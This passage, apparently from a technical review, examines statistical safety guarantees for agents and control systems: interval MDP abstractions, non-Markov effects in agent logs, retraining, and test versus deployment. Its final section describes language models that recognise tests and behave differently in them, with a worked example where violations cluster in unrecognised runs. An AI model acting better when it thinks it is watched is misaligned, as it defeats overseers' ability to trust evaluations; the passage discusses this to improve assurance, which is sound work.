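In practice, the method did much better than the theory requires. Over ten repetitions in a set of small environments, it reached the required safety level almost everywhere, and most exceptions were in the larger state spaces. Goodall and Belardinelli also tested a version for video games, in which a neural network learns to simulate the game and the program estimates risk from simulated futures. In a submarine game, this version scored higher than the other methods tested and had a low rate of violations. Its guarantee holds only if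 the simulation is accurate, which the method doesn't establish.

### Systems with continuous states

A robot's position and speed are real numbers, so engineers can't query a policy in every state or count visits to each one. In *Constructing MDP Abstractions Using Data with Formal Guarantees*, Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2022) divide the state space into cells and pick a representative point in each. From each point, they run the system for one step many times under each control input and count how often it lands in each cell. They use these counts to build an interval MDP.

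The real system is rarely exactly at a representative point, so they also use further samples to compute a limit on how far its path can stray from the path of the finite model. This requires a known limit on how sharply the system's behaviour changes between neighbouring states. The number of samples needed and the number of cells both grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 20 cells along each dimension, two dimensions need 400 cells and six need 64 million.

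The example is a simulated jet engine compressor with two dimensions. The check used 553,559 sampled states, with 783 draws of the random noise for each. At a 98% confidence level, the two paths stay within 0.7 of each other for five steps with probability at least 0.9.

That is too loose to prove anything about safety here. The compressor has to stay inside a square with sides of length 1, and shrinking the square by 0.7 from every edge to allow for the possible gap would leave nothing. Lavaei and colleagues designed the controller with a different finite model, fitted to 100,000 observations without a confidence level. The controller kept the compressor inside the square in all ten simulated runs they plotted.

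### When an abstract state hides the past

Grouping many situations into one abstract state can break the Markov assumption. Suppose an agent retries a failed tool call up to five times. In 100 recorded runs, the first retry works 80 times. In the other 20, the agent keeps repeating the same mistake, so the four later retries also fail.

The log contains 180 retries, of which 80 worked. A chain with a single "retry" state therefore gives each retry a success probability of 0.44 and predicts that 95% of runs succeed within five retries, but the true figure is 80%. With a uniform prior, the confidence that at least 90% of runs succeed within five retries would be 0.98, and more data of the same kind would push it towards 1. A PAC guarantee doesn't help, because it compares the learned chain with a true chain on the same abstract states, and no such chain exists here. *ProbGuard* says that its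 guarantee doesn't cover errors from a poor abstraction.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses two checks before it accepts a chain. One compares the predicted and observed times to success. The other is a memory test, which checks whether a chain that also uses the previous state fits the data better, after a penalty for its extra parameters. On 15 synthetic data sets in which the previous state mattered, the memory test caught the problem every time and the time comparison never did. Both checks would probably catch the repeated retries. But the memory test covers only one extra step of history, so it could miss the effect of a document that the agent read ten steps earlier.

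In its main test, the method recovered the success times on seven sets of new traces. However, all those traces came from true Markov chains, so the test doesn't show that real agents' traces are Markov.

Adding history to the states quickly increases their number. Ten abstract states become 1,000 if each has to record the last three steps. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to guide the choice of abstraction, which may produce more useful states than automatic clustering. When any method chooses its states by looking at the traces, the usual posterior leaves out the uncertainty about that choice because it treats the states as given. Engineers can avoid this problem by choosing the states with one part of the log and counting transitions in another.

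### After retraining

Counts of how the environment responded remain usable after retraining, but a Markov chain learned from an agent's runs describes only the agent that produced those runs. Engineers therefore need new traces after changing the model version or even the prompt.

The stored counts may also cover the wrong states. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) notes that estimates of abstraction error often assume a fixed data distribution, but a learning agent keeps changing which states it visits. In his example, a warehouse robot trained in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. He proposes updating the error estimates during learning and marking such routes as uncertified.

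A Bayesian posterior does part of this automatically if the model allows for a collision on the shortcut. The robot has no data from the shortcut, so C falls when the new policy relies on it.

### Tests and real use

Even with the right states and plenty of fresh data, the counts describe the agent only under test conditions, which testers may deliberately make unusual. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters to find out what they can do. When abstract states merge different situations, the transition probabilities also depend on the mix of tasks, so they change if real users bring more of the hard cases, even if the agent stays the same.

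Some language models say outright that they think they are being tested, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

Suppose an agent commits ten violations in 1,000 test runs. With a uniform prior, the confidence that the violation probability is at most 2% is 0.99. But if the agent classified 800 of those runs as tests and committed no violations in them, all ten violations occurred in the other 200, a rate of 5%. We should expect that 5% rate in real use, where nothing suggests to the agent that it is being tested. More test runs with the same mix would increase confidence in an estimate near 1%, which is too low for real use.

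The engineers could compare runs in which the agent mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it. Records from monitored real use are better evidence. If five of the first 100 real runs ended in a violation, the violation rate would clearly appear higher than in testing, because five or more violations would have a probability of less than 1% based on the test record.
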